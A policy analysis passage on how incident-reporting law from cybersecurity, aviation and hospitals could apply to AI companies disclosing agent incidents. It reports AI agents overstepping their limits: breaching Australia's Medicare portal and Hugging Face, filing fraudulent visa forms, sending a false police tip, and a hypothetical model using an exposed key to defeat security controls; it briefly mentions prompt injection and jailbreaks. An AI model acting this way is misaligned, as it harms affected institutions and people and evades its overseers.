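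Earlier detection depends on the third and fourth practices, which cover monitoring. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people cannot read so much data. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. A government that punished late notices without asking about monitoring could discourage companies from searching their old logs thoroughly, because they would have to explain the incidents they found.

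Anthropic's disclosure also differed by audience, and the government had facts that the public did not get from the company. A report it published late on 9 October confirmed several incidents, including the one in Philadelphia. Curi and colleagues found that the report gave no details about the other government agencies involved, and a State Department official supplied the number and dates of the visa applications.

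### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

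The delay was about as long as in the Philadelphia case, but the two dates do not show what caused it. If OpenAI noticed the breach in June, it kept a foreign government uninformed for three months, and the remedy would be a reporting deadline. If it noticed only in September, its monitoring failed, though it may have notified the government quickly, and the remedy would be better detection. An investigator would need to know when OpenAI discovered the breach before recommending either.

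The case also shows that, under the American arrangements, a company could tell NIST, the NSA and CISA about such a breach without promptly telling Australia. Under the agencies' practices, a developer whose agent entered a foreign government's system would need to contact that government directly, as an affected party. In its statement, the White House likewise asks companies to work with affected systems, but Australia cannot enforce an American request.

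### What protects a candid report

A candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. In an opinion piece, Hoefer points out that these details are as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

Making the guidance voluntary does little to reduce that risk. A company breaks no law by staying silent, but voluntary guidance cannot create legal privilege or bind a court. Even if NIST, the NSA and CISA promised to keep a report to themselves, another agency with the right powers could still demand the underlying logs from the company. The public can also request records that federal agencies hold, subject to exceptions for material such as confidential business information. Meserole's question to Congress about when volunteered information might become public applies to these reports.

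The law protects the sharing of some cyber threat data. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports on a December White House memo that encourages more of this sharing. But an AI agent that files a visa form may not count as a cyber threat, so the protection may not cover information about it.

The task force's statement offers no safe harbour either. In the same passage, the task force asks companies to report incidents and to cooperate fully with law enforcement. It also described the incidents that Anthropic had just disclosed voluntarily as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. This severity may be justified, because some of the conduct was months old and people outside the company had borne the consequences. But other developers saw a company publicly rebuked almost immediately after it came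 forward. A developer with a similar event in its logs now has a reason to stay silent unless it expects the event to be discovered, in which case it has a reason to report faster.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2026 it used that power on AI companies. CBS News reported that the agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The inquiry had begun in the summer and concerned possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

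Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

An incident report could be important evidence in such an inquiry. Suppose a company tells its customers that its agents cannot act outside the systems they have permission to use. A report that an agent had done so would help the FTC argue that the claim was deceptive, especially if the report showed that engineers had known about the problem for months.

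It is not publicly known whether voluntary disclosures prompted the FTC's demands. The inquiry was already under way when Anthropic made its October disclosures, so they could not have started it. The companies' accounts of the Hugging Face breach and related incidents came out in July and August, so they could have contributed, but so could press coverage, complaints or Hugging Face's own notice. The demand for executives' testimony came after the October disclosures and could be connected to them, but people at other companies also received demands, which suggests that the FTC was not reacting only to Anthropic's report.

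Ferguson chairs the FTC and also helps lead the task force that tells developers to report at once, which makes the uncertainty harder for companies to ignore. There is no public evidence that the task force has passed a company's disclosure to FTC investigators. But a lawyer reviewing a notice to the task force has to assume that the head of an enforcement agency may read it, and will probably advise the engineers to leave out anything they are not sure of.

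## Cybersecurity: one law for sharing, another for reporting

An AI company that volunteers details of an incident to the US government has few legal assurances about how officials will use them. A company that discloses a cyberattack has more, because two statutes limit how officials can use the information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects organisations that voluntarily share technical details of cyber threats. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires some organisations to report attacks on them to the federal agency CISA. Congress has let the sharing law lapse at least once, and the reporting requirement has not yet taken effect.

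### What the 2015 Act allows and protects

The 2015 Act covers two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a flaw in a program, a way of defeating a security control or the harm an attack caused. A "defensive measure" is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a software rule that blocks a malicious file.

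A company may share this information with any other company, with state and local governments, and with the federal government. It must do so for a cybersecurity purpose, and it must first remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. Sharing is voluntary, and receiving a warning creates no new legal duty to act on it.

The Act's protection against lawsuits is strong but covers only the sharing itself. Suppose a bank finds a malicious file in its email system and sends a copy to three rivals. If a customer sues the bank for sending the file, the court must dismiss the case, but a lawsuit over the poor security that let the attacker in can go ahead. To get this protection when sharing with the federal government, a company generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security.

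Under the Act, companies also do not break antitrust law by exchanging threat information or helping each other respond to threats. The Act still forbids them to fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts or swap customer lists or plans for future competition. The three rivals in the example could discuss how to block the file, but not what each will charge for safer accounts.

Information that companies share with the federal government is exempt from federal and state public-records laws, and sharing it does not waive trade secrets or legal privilege. No federal, state or local government may use this information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions.

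This limit on regulators has exceptions. Agencies may use the information when writing cybersecurity rules. Officials may also use it to respond to a specific threat of death or serious harm and to prosecute certain crimes, such as identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. A regulator could also argue from the word "lawful" that the limit does not protect conduct that was already illegal.

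### Miller's testimony on the reporting bill

While Congress was drafting the reporting law, John Miller, general counsel of the Information Technology Industry Council, testified to a House subcommittee on 1 September 2021. The council lobbies for technology companies, many of which would have to report incidents or had customers that would. Miller (2021), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act*, warned legislators not to confuse incident reporting, which covers past events, with threat information sharing, which concerns future attacks. The council thought threat sharing should stay voluntary.

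Miller separated both from data breach notification, which tells people or authorities that someone has gained access to personal data. One attack can lead to all three. A hospital might report a break-in to CISA, write to the patients whose records the attackers took, and send other hospitals the attackers' internet addresses.

The bill's drafters planned to apply the 2015 Act's liability protection to incident reports, but Miller pointed out that it mostly covers cyber threat indicators. Incident reports contain other information, such as which services went down and for how long. Congress eventually wrote separate protections into CIRCIA.

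Miller also objected to requiring reports of "potential" incidents and near misses. He argued that officials would receive more reports than they could sort through and would have trouble finding the serious ones. The concern is reasonable, but his testimony includes no figures to support it, and a short form or a good sorting system might also address it.

The final law gave the council much of what it wanted. It excludes near misses, restricts how regulators can use reports, and places the reporting duty on the organisation that was attacked, not on its suppliers. The council also wanted the 72-hour deadline to start once a company had verified an incident. Congress instead started it when the company "reasonably believes" one has occurred, so a company cannot wait until its investigation is over to report.

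### Who must report under CIRCIA, and when

The statute (*Cyber Incident Reporting*, 2022) applies to organisations in critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and health care, and leaves CISA to decide which organisations it covers. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover organisations in 16 sectors if they are too large to count as small businesses, plus some categories of any size, including hospitals. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks put the total at about 316,000 organisations (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

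CISA also has to define the incidents that count, but only within limits set by Congress. An incident must involve at least one of the following:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, or a serious effect on the safety of operations
- a disruption of business or industrial operations
- unauthorised access or disruption that came through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider

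A security test that the system's owner asked for does not count if the testers acted in good faith.

The organisation has 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The ransom deadline applies even if the attack would otherwise be too small to report. Where the information is available, the report must describe the systems affected, the flaws the attackers exploited, the defences in place and the methods the attackers used. This is much more than the "short and plain statement" that the state AI laws require. The organisation must send updates when it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that it has resolved the incident.

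CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident excludes events that "imminently, but not actually" put a system or its information at risk. If an attacker gets a working password for a power company's control system but an alarm locks the account before they can log in, the company may not have to report it.

The company might still want to tell CISA. The reporting law provides for voluntary reports of incidents below the threshold and gives them the same protections as mandatory reports. Read literally, though, this provision covers only "cyber incidents", which excludes a pure near miss. The company would do better to share the attacker's method as a threat indicator under the 2015 Act. American cybersecurity law therefore leaves near misses to voluntary sharing, and protects that sharing only while the 2015 Act remains in force.

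### Protections for reports, and what happens to the silent

CIRCIA's protections resemble those for sharing, with some important differences:

| | 2015 Act (sharing) | CIRCIA (reporting) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | None over sharing or receiving threat information | None based solely on the submission of a report |
| Use as evidence in court | No general bar | Barred for the report and for drafts made solely to prepare it |
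| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Use by regulators | Barred for lawful activities, but may inform cybersecurity rules | Barred if the report is the only source, but may inform cybersecurity rules |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes | None |

The bar on evidence matters most to a company that expects to be sued. A plaintiff cannot obtain the company's report to CISA or its drafts, but can still demand the logs, emails and other records that the company would have kept anyway. Injured people can therefore still get the facts of an attack, and the company can be candid with CISA without its report becoming evidence against it. The bar on regulatory use does not apply if a regulator expressly lets companies meet its own reporting requirement by filing with CISA.

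If CISA suspects that an organisation has failed to report, it can ask for information. After 72 hours without an adequate answer, the agency's director can issue a subpoena. If the organisation ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General can go to court, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. CISA's rules must also cover other penalties, such as barring companies from federal contracts. The statute sets no fine for a late or missing report.

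The protections help enforce the reporting requirement by giving a company that has missed its deadline a strong reason to cooperate with CISA's first request. Under the U.S. Code, an organisation's answers to that request are protected as if it had reported on time. If the director has to subpoena the information, the agency may pass it to regulators or prosecutors, who may use it in a case against the organisation.

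CISA must also check each report immediately for ongoing threats and quickly send anonymised warnings and defensive measures to others who need them. Every quarter, it must publish what it has learned from the reports as a whole. So although Congress separated the duty to report from the permission to share, it requires CISA to share information from the reports it receives. The state AI laws have no equivalent requirement to warn other developers.

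Both kinds of disclosure can go to CISA, so they are kept apart by legal rules rather than by institutions. Emil Sayegh, who runs the security company CyberSheath, told Poireault that CIRCIA would turn CISA into "a meaningful enforcement authority". Companies used to treating the agency as a partner may become more careful about what they volunteer, despite the protections.

### The final rule is still pending

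CIRCIA's main duties don't apply until CISA issues a final rule. The agency published its proposed rule in April 2024, but missed both the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it and a later target of May 2026.

The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, although other laws require reports to other bodies. Many comments on the proposed rule asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and closer alignment with those other laws.

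More than four years after Congress passed the reporting law, there is therefore no evidence about whether its protections make companies more candid, so AI policymakers can copy its design but can't yet cite results to support it.

### How well sharing has worked

The sharing law has a longer record. The inspectors general of the intelligence community and six federal departments reviewed it and judged sharing "adequate", according to the law firm Wiley's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*. Wiley's lawyers have a stake in the law's reputation, since they were involved in passing the 2015 Act and argue that newer reporting duties should offer similar protection. Even so, their account of the review is mixed.

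Companies held back from sharing information because of competition, legal risk and possible harm to their business. Some worried about "regulatory consequences" if they cooperated with law enforcement. They had these worries even though the law restricts how regulators can use what companies share and requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over it, though these protections may have reduced the fear.

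Government agencies were also reluctant to share. Some passed threat information only to other agencies or to the industries they oversee, and some withheld it to protect ongoing operations. Many agencies could not easily turn classified information into a version that companies could read.

The worst problems were with Automated Indicator Sharing, the Department of Homeland Security's system for exchanging indicators in real time. It sent everyone the same feed, often without the context or timing they needed to tell whether an item mattered to them. A hospital's security staff might receive thousands of suspicious addresses with no way to tell which ones attackers were using against hospitals that week. The department has since added reliability scores.

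The number of indicators shared through the system also fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to a 2024 report by the department's inspector general. Officials linked much of the fall to one federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns. The drop is therefore weak evidence about companies' fear of liability, but it shows how much a sharing system can depend on a single large contributor. The figure also excludes what companies exchange privately or through their industry centres, where the 2015 Act protects them as well.

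### The lapse and the fight over renewal

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire on 30 September 2025 and did not renew it in time, so its protections lapsed on 1 October, the day a government shutdown began. The law that ended the shutdown restored them on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026.

Companies could still share information during the lapse, and what they had shared earlier stayed protected. For new sharing, they had to rely on ordinary antitrust, privacy and contract law. There is little evidence of what companies did in those six weeks, and it is hard to interpret. The shutdown sent many of CISA's staff home, so a fall in sharing with the government could have been due to the staff shortage as easily as to legal caution. Many companies also expected Congress to restore the protections, so they had less reason to change their habits.

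Accounts of what happened next differ. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026) reported in December that Congress had let the protections lapse in January. But *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that a stopgap was keeping them in place until 11 December 2026. Both can be right if the protections expired when the first extension ended and Congress later revived them.

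*Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a coalition of 35 industry groups, representing banks, utilities and other industries, has pressed Congress for a longer renewal. The coalition wants the protections to last through 2035 and hopes to attach them to the annual defence bill. Its warning that sharing could suffer is a prediction from organisations that benefit from the protections. Still, repeated short extensions make it harder for a company to decide whether to join a sharing programme, because it cannot know if the law will protect it in a few weeks' time.

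### The December 2026 memo

On 7 December, four days before the stopgap was due to end, the White House gave agencies 12 months to review their policies and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (quoted by Geller). In the memo, which covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, the White House also asked agencies to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can create. Stan adds that companies would remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report.

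The administration wants to widen the 2015 Act's protection, according to the South Korean report *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026). The Act protects a company from lawsuits over sharing information, whereas the memo contemplates some protection from liability for the incident itself, which would be a considerable change.

A presidential memo can provide only part of this protection. The president can tell executive agencies to be more lenient in enforcement against companies that come forward, but cannot order a court to dismiss an injured customer's lawsuit, stop a state attorney general from investigating, or replace the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption if the Act expires. Companies would have a promise of leniency from some federal agencies, which a later administration could withdraw.

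### What the two laws would cover in AI

The 2015 Act is well suited to ordinary attacks on AI companies. If someone tries to steal a model's weights, corrupts its training data or hides commands in a web page to make an agent send out private files, the developer can share the attacker's methods with other developers, and the antitrust exemption would apply.

The Act less clearly covers jailbreaks. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison has defeated a safeguard, but has not necessarily harmed the security of any computer system or the information on it. The Act also excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service. Some of the jailbreaks that the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange might therefore fall outside the Act's protection.

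A model that acts outside its instructions with no attacker involved is a harder case. The Act defines a threat as an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system's security, and it does not expressly require a human to make that effort. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the traces they left would probably have qualified as threat indicators, whether a person or a model was responsible. Hugging Face could then have shared those traces with every large developer and been legally protected in doing so.

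The 2015 Act would probably not protect a developer that shared details of a control incident like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, in which the agent defeated no security control.

In the invented case of the forgotten access key, the exposed key is a security vulnerability and the script is a way of defeating a security control, so the company could probably share information about both. How often the model tries such things, how it was trained and what it wrote in its reasoning would be harder to fit into the definition. Other developers need this information to judge whether their own models might behave the same way.

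CIRCIA has a different weakness for AI, because it places the duty to report on the organisation that "experiences" the incident. In the Hugging Face breach, Hugging Face would have had to report if the final rule covered it and the harm was substantial enough. OpenAI held the logs and knew which model was responsible, but it would have had to report only if its own systems had also suffered a qualifying incident. This arrangement makes sense when the other party is a criminal who will never file a report, but when the source is a known company's AI agent, it doesn't require the party with the best evidence to report.

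## Aviation: confidential reports to a body that is not the regulator

CIRCIA's protections have no track record yet, but aviation has for fifty years protected people who report safety problems. The American system began after a crash that a warning might have prevented.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Washington's Dulles airport in cloud. A controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were still 44 nautical miles away, without giving them a minimum altitude. They took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet. On the way down, the captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but the crew decided the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, according to *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, published by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration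 (FAA).

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way. *Early Warning* explains that the weather was good, so they could see the mountain and correct the mistake. The pilots reported the mistake through United's new internal reporting programme, and the airline warned its other pilots and notified the FAA. But NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) recounts that there was no established channel for warning other airlines.

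The regulator, the FAA, therefore knew about the near miss. Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system that followed, recalled that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information" (*Safety through confidentiality*, AOPA, a pilots' association). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers were misunderstanding each other's terms. A legal duty to report the near miss would have changed little, because the FAA already had the warning and did not pass it on.

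### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

In May 1975 the FAA invited pilots, controllers and others to report safety problems to it voluntarily. It promised not to discipline them unless the event involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. According to Connell, the programme received no reports in its first six months.

Pilots had reasons to doubt the promise. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA study of near mid-air collisions, in which participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out the data they supplied. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

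The FAA turned to NASA, which does aviation research and cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center were already studying human error in flying. Their Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, with FAA funding, and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, a NASA scientist.

Other things changed when NASA began receiving the reports. Eisenbraun records that the main aviation organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA promised to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database. Connell credits the FAA's deputy administrator with insisting on strong immunity. The jump in reports shows that a regulator's promise of leniency was not enough by itself, but because these changes came together, we cannot tell how much NASA's independence contributed.

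### One report from submission to alert

Suppose an airline pilot misreads a confusing chart and descends 500 feet too low before the crew notices and climbs back. That evening the pilot fills in NASA's online form. The top section, called the identification strip, holds the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what the staff do next:

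1. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They also check for accidents and crimes, which NASA must pass on with the pilot's name.
2. If the chart could mislead another crew, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can correct it.
3. An analyst may telephone the pilot to ask, for example, which line of the chart was confusing. If other people reported the same event, the staff combine the reports into one record.
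4. The staff return the identification strip to the pilot with a time stamp and keep no copy. They also remove any other detail that could identify someone. In the public database, the airport becomes "ZZZ".
5. If the analysts choose the report for the database, they classify it by type of event and cause, and a colleague checks the result. NASA then destroys the original.

The analysts are pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

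NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. Of the 130 alerts it sent in the system's first three months, recipients had answered 108 and were acting on 70. In 2023, NASA sent an alert that pilots' and controllers' charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and an FAA office replied that it expected to correct the charts by 5 October.

Pilots at other airlines can learn from the incident through the database or NASA's monthly newsletter, *Callback*, sources that TWA's pilots did not have in 1974.

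NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total so far at more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts. NASA now generally receives over 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and sent 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. The other reports can still be useful, because several that look trivial separately may point to a common cause. But someone has to read them all, and Connell said on retiring in 2018 that the system's funding had been flat since 1997.

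### The waiver of penalties

A pilot who reports to NASA gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case unless the report is about an accident or a crime.

Second, the FAA will waive the penalty even if it learns of the violation in another way, such as from a radar recording. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions:

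- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report, so NASA does not need to keep a list of who reported. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence.

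The waiver was once much broader. If anyone reported an incident in time, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish this immunity because it interfered with enforcement. Aviation groups objected, and the two sides settled on a narrower waiver.

William Reynard, who directed the system from 1980 to 1996, thought that a reporting system could conceivably succeed without a waiver of penalties, but not without the limit on using reports (Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*). The system has always had some form of both protections, so its record cannot show whether he was right. Connell said that about 42% of reports do not involve breaking rules, which suggests that many people report without needing a waiver.

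### The duty to notify accident investigators

Federal rules separately require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately of an accident, which broadly means that someone has died or been seriously injured, or that the aircraft has been substantially damaged. The operator must also report certain other incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. These include a few near misses, such as when an airline crew had to obey a collision warning to avoid a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft.

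The NTSB cannot punish pilots either, but the FAA takes part in its investigations and can. A report to NASA does not replace any report that other rules require, so one event can call for both:

| Event | Notice to the NTSB | Report to NASA |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot descends 500 feet too low and climbs back | Not required | Voluntary and protected |
| A crew obeys a collision warning to avert a substantial risk of collision | Required immediately | Voluntary and protected |
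| Two aircraft collide and someone suffers serious injury | Required immediately | Not protected. NASA forwards it, with the name, to the NTSB and the FAA |

After the collision warning, the airline notifies investigators which flight was involved and when. The pilot can separately tell NASA that they were tired and misheard an instruction. The FAA may open a case after learning of the airline's notice, but it has to use evidence other than the NASA report, and the pilot can still ask for the waiver.

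The confidential channel does not cover accidents, and NASA asks people not to use it to report them. Investigators can interview a surviving crew, but Reynard notes that fear of liability often keeps people from admitting errors after an accident. The system therefore protects candour about small failures but not about accidents in which people are badly hurt, when the public has the strongest claim to an explanation.

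### One European law for both kinds of report

The EU's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, covers both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other staff must report listed events within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. People can voluntarily report anything else they consider a danger.

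Both kinds of report have the same protections. Authorities and employers may not use the reports to assign blame or liability. Governments may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only from a report, and employers may not penalise staff for what they report. The protections do not cover wilful misconduct or the most serious negligence, and national criminal law can still apply. Copenhagen Airport tells people who fill in its form that it will use the report only to improve safety.

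A controller who is unsure whether an event is on the mandatory list can report it and be protected either way. The law also requires organisations to analyse the events they learn about and to send the authority any early findings about a safety risk within 30 days.

In the EU, the authority that receives the reports may be the regulator itself, and the EU relies on legal limits on what the regulator can do with them. The American system has legal limits too, but it also keeps the pilot's name from the regulator.

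### Denmark's reform of 2001

Denmark had tried the European approach earlier. Its pilots filed voluntary reports with no protection from prosecution or the press. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the regulator to reveal the contents of some reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the Danish regulator.

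SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes a Danish law that took effect in August 2001 and made incident reporting compulsory and confidential. Staff who fail to report an incident can be fined, but those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline for it. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence. An employer may retrain someone or take them off duty for safety reasons, but not as a punishment.

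Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year after the reform, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN, an international network for sharing aviation safety information. The 15 earlier reports all concerned losses of separation, in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. Controllers filed 40 to 50 reports of that kind in the first year after the reform, about three times as many as before. Most of the other reports were about events that controllers had not previously reported at all, so the 65-fold rise that advocates like to cite compares different things.

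Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Some of that rise may have been a recovery. If reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the reform, a 75% increase would have brought them to only 88% of that level.

### Whether protection mattered more than voluntariness

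The Danish reform shows that people will report in large numbers under a legal duty if the law also protects them. It cannot show which part of the reform caused the increase, because the duty, confidentiality and immunity all began together. The air traffic control company also briefed its controllers, introduced electronic forms, set up a department of investigators and began telling people the outcome of their reports, any of which could have encouraged reporting.

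The fall after 1997 is better evidence for the importance of protection, since reporting was voluntary both before and after the disclosure. A Dutch case also suggests that protection matters. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers after a Delta airliner had to abandon its take-off in Amsterdam in 1998 because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon wrote for FlightGlobal that, according to Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, the prosecution led to a 50% fall in reporting. Both accounts come from organisations that wanted stronger protection, and neither rules out other causes.

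These cases suggest that protecting people who report matters more than whether reporting is voluntary. The FAA's first programme was voluntary and received no reports, while Denmark's was compulsory and received thousands a year. But nobody tried the Danish protections without the duty to report, so the duty may also have increased the number of reports. Reynard argued that compulsory reports tend to be more superficial because people just fill in the blanks. The Danish totals can't confirm or refute this, because they don't measure how useful the reports were.

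### What voluntary reports cannot measure

The number of reports cannot be used to tell whether flying has become safer or more dangerous, because it does not show how many mistakes went unreported. If pilots file 100 reports about a confusing chart, they may have made 200 mistakes and reported half of them, or made 1,000 and reported a tenth.

The trade publication AIN (2025) described this problem when reports to a separate voluntary programme, run by a safety foundation for charter operators, fell during 2025. The foundation thought flying might have become safer, winter weather might have raised the earlier figures, or staff might have taken part less. NASA's system was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month, which made the last explanation more likely.

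The people who report are also not a representative sample. Airline pilots filed 53% of NASA's reports in February 2026 and controllers filed 3%, but these shares don't measure how many mistakes each group made or saw. Pilots who think they have broken a rule have an extra reason to file, because they may need the waiver. Analysts then choose which reports to put in the public database, which held about 7% of the total in 2018. Counts of events in the database therefore partly reflect what the analysts found interesting.

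Compulsory reporting reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people can still miss an event or decide not to report it. In Denmark, recorded runway incursions by private pilots, in which an aircraft is on a runway when it should not be, rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, after the regulator ran a campaign about them, then fell to 9 by 2006. The campaign may have helped pilots recognise incursions before it helped them avoid them, but neither effect can be confirmed from the counts alone.

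De-identification also means that NASA's analysts cannot ask the pilot further questions once they have returned the strip, and that outsiders cannot check the pilot's account against the airline's records. To find out how often something happens, airlines can use data from flight recorders, which capture an aircraft's movements whether or not anyone reports them.

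## Hospitals: legal privilege for safety records, and its limits

NASA's system protects pilots mainly from the regulator. Doctors and nurses who write down a mistake also worry that the patient might sue and ask a court for what they wrote. Since 2005, American law has given some hospital safety records legal privilege, which generally keeps them out of lawsuits. Courts are still deciding which records qualify.

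The idea came from *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report first released in 1999 by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. The report estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year and attributed most errors to faulty systems rather than reckless staff.

### Why the Institute wanted two systems

*To Err Is Human* recommended that hospitals, and later other providers, report deaths and serious injuries to state governments. Separate voluntary systems would collect reports of near misses and errors that did little harm. It described accountability and learning as compatible in principle but "difficult to satisfy simultaneously" in practice.

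It argued that reporting should be mandatory because the public has a right to know about unsafe conditions and to expect hospitals to fix them. Requiring every hospital to report would also make them all spend something on safety, so careful hospitals would not be at a competitive disadvantage to careless ones. Serious injuries suit mandatory reporting because they are easy to identify and hard to conceal.

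The committee wanted to keep that duty narrow because a report is useful only if someone analyses it. Some states already required reports, and New York was receiving about 20,000 a year, but few states looked for general trends in them. Colorado received too few reports at first, with only 17 in the first two years of its programme.

Voluntary reports could reveal a weakness before it hurt anyone. If many hospitals pooled them, analysts could also spot errors too rare for one hospital to recognise as a pattern. The committee considered a single national system like NASA's but did not recommend one. It worried about the volume of reports and doubted that one group of analysts could understand everything from surgery to home care.

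Some members of the Institute of Medicine committee wanted to protect all reports from lawsuits, while others thought the public had a right to the information. The committee recommended legal privilege for voluntary reports but not for mandatory reports of serious harm, and said states should investigate before releasing anything to the public.

Dividing reports by severity makes sense, because a near miss leaves no injured patient who needs the record to win compensation. But if a hospital ignores five near misses with the same pump and the sixth error injures a patient, the privilege keeps that patient from using the earlier reports to show that the hospital knew about the danger.

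Cohen (2000) disagreed with the mandatory half, arguing in *Why error reporting systems should be voluntary* that voluntary systems provide better information for reducing errors. Cohen was president of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which ran a voluntary reporting system.

### What the 2005 Act protects

Congress addressed voluntary reporting in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 and left state reporting laws in place. By November 2014, 26 states and the District of Columbia had systems for reporting harm to patients, according to *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), guidance from the federal health department (HHS).

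Under the Act, a hospital can send safety information to a patient safety organisation, a public or private body listed by HHS whose main activity is improving the safety and quality of care. The organisation analyses the information and gives the hospital feedback. It must have qualified staff and contracts with more than one provider, and it cannot be a health insurer.

The privilege covers "patient safety work product". Most of this is material that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation and then reports to it, provided that the material could improve care. The term also covers the patient safety organisation's own safety work and the hospital's deliberations within its "patient safety evaluation system", which is its process for collecting and analysing information for reporting. HHS extends the protection to material as soon as the hospital documents that it has entered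 this system, so hospitals need not rush to report everything.

Suppose a nurse nearly gives a patient the wrong drug because two vials look alike. The hospital's safety team writes an analysis for its patient safety organisation, which finds the same mix-up at four other hospitals and warns the rest. Patients' lawyers, licensing boards and people filing public-records requests cannot obtain the analysis. The hospital is not allowed to punish the nurse for reporting the mistake in good faith.

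The privilege has few exceptions. A judge can release the analysis for a criminal case after reading it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime that cannot reasonably be obtained elsewhere. The analysis can also be released if every provider it identifies agrees. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material without permission faces a fine of up to $10,000 for each act.

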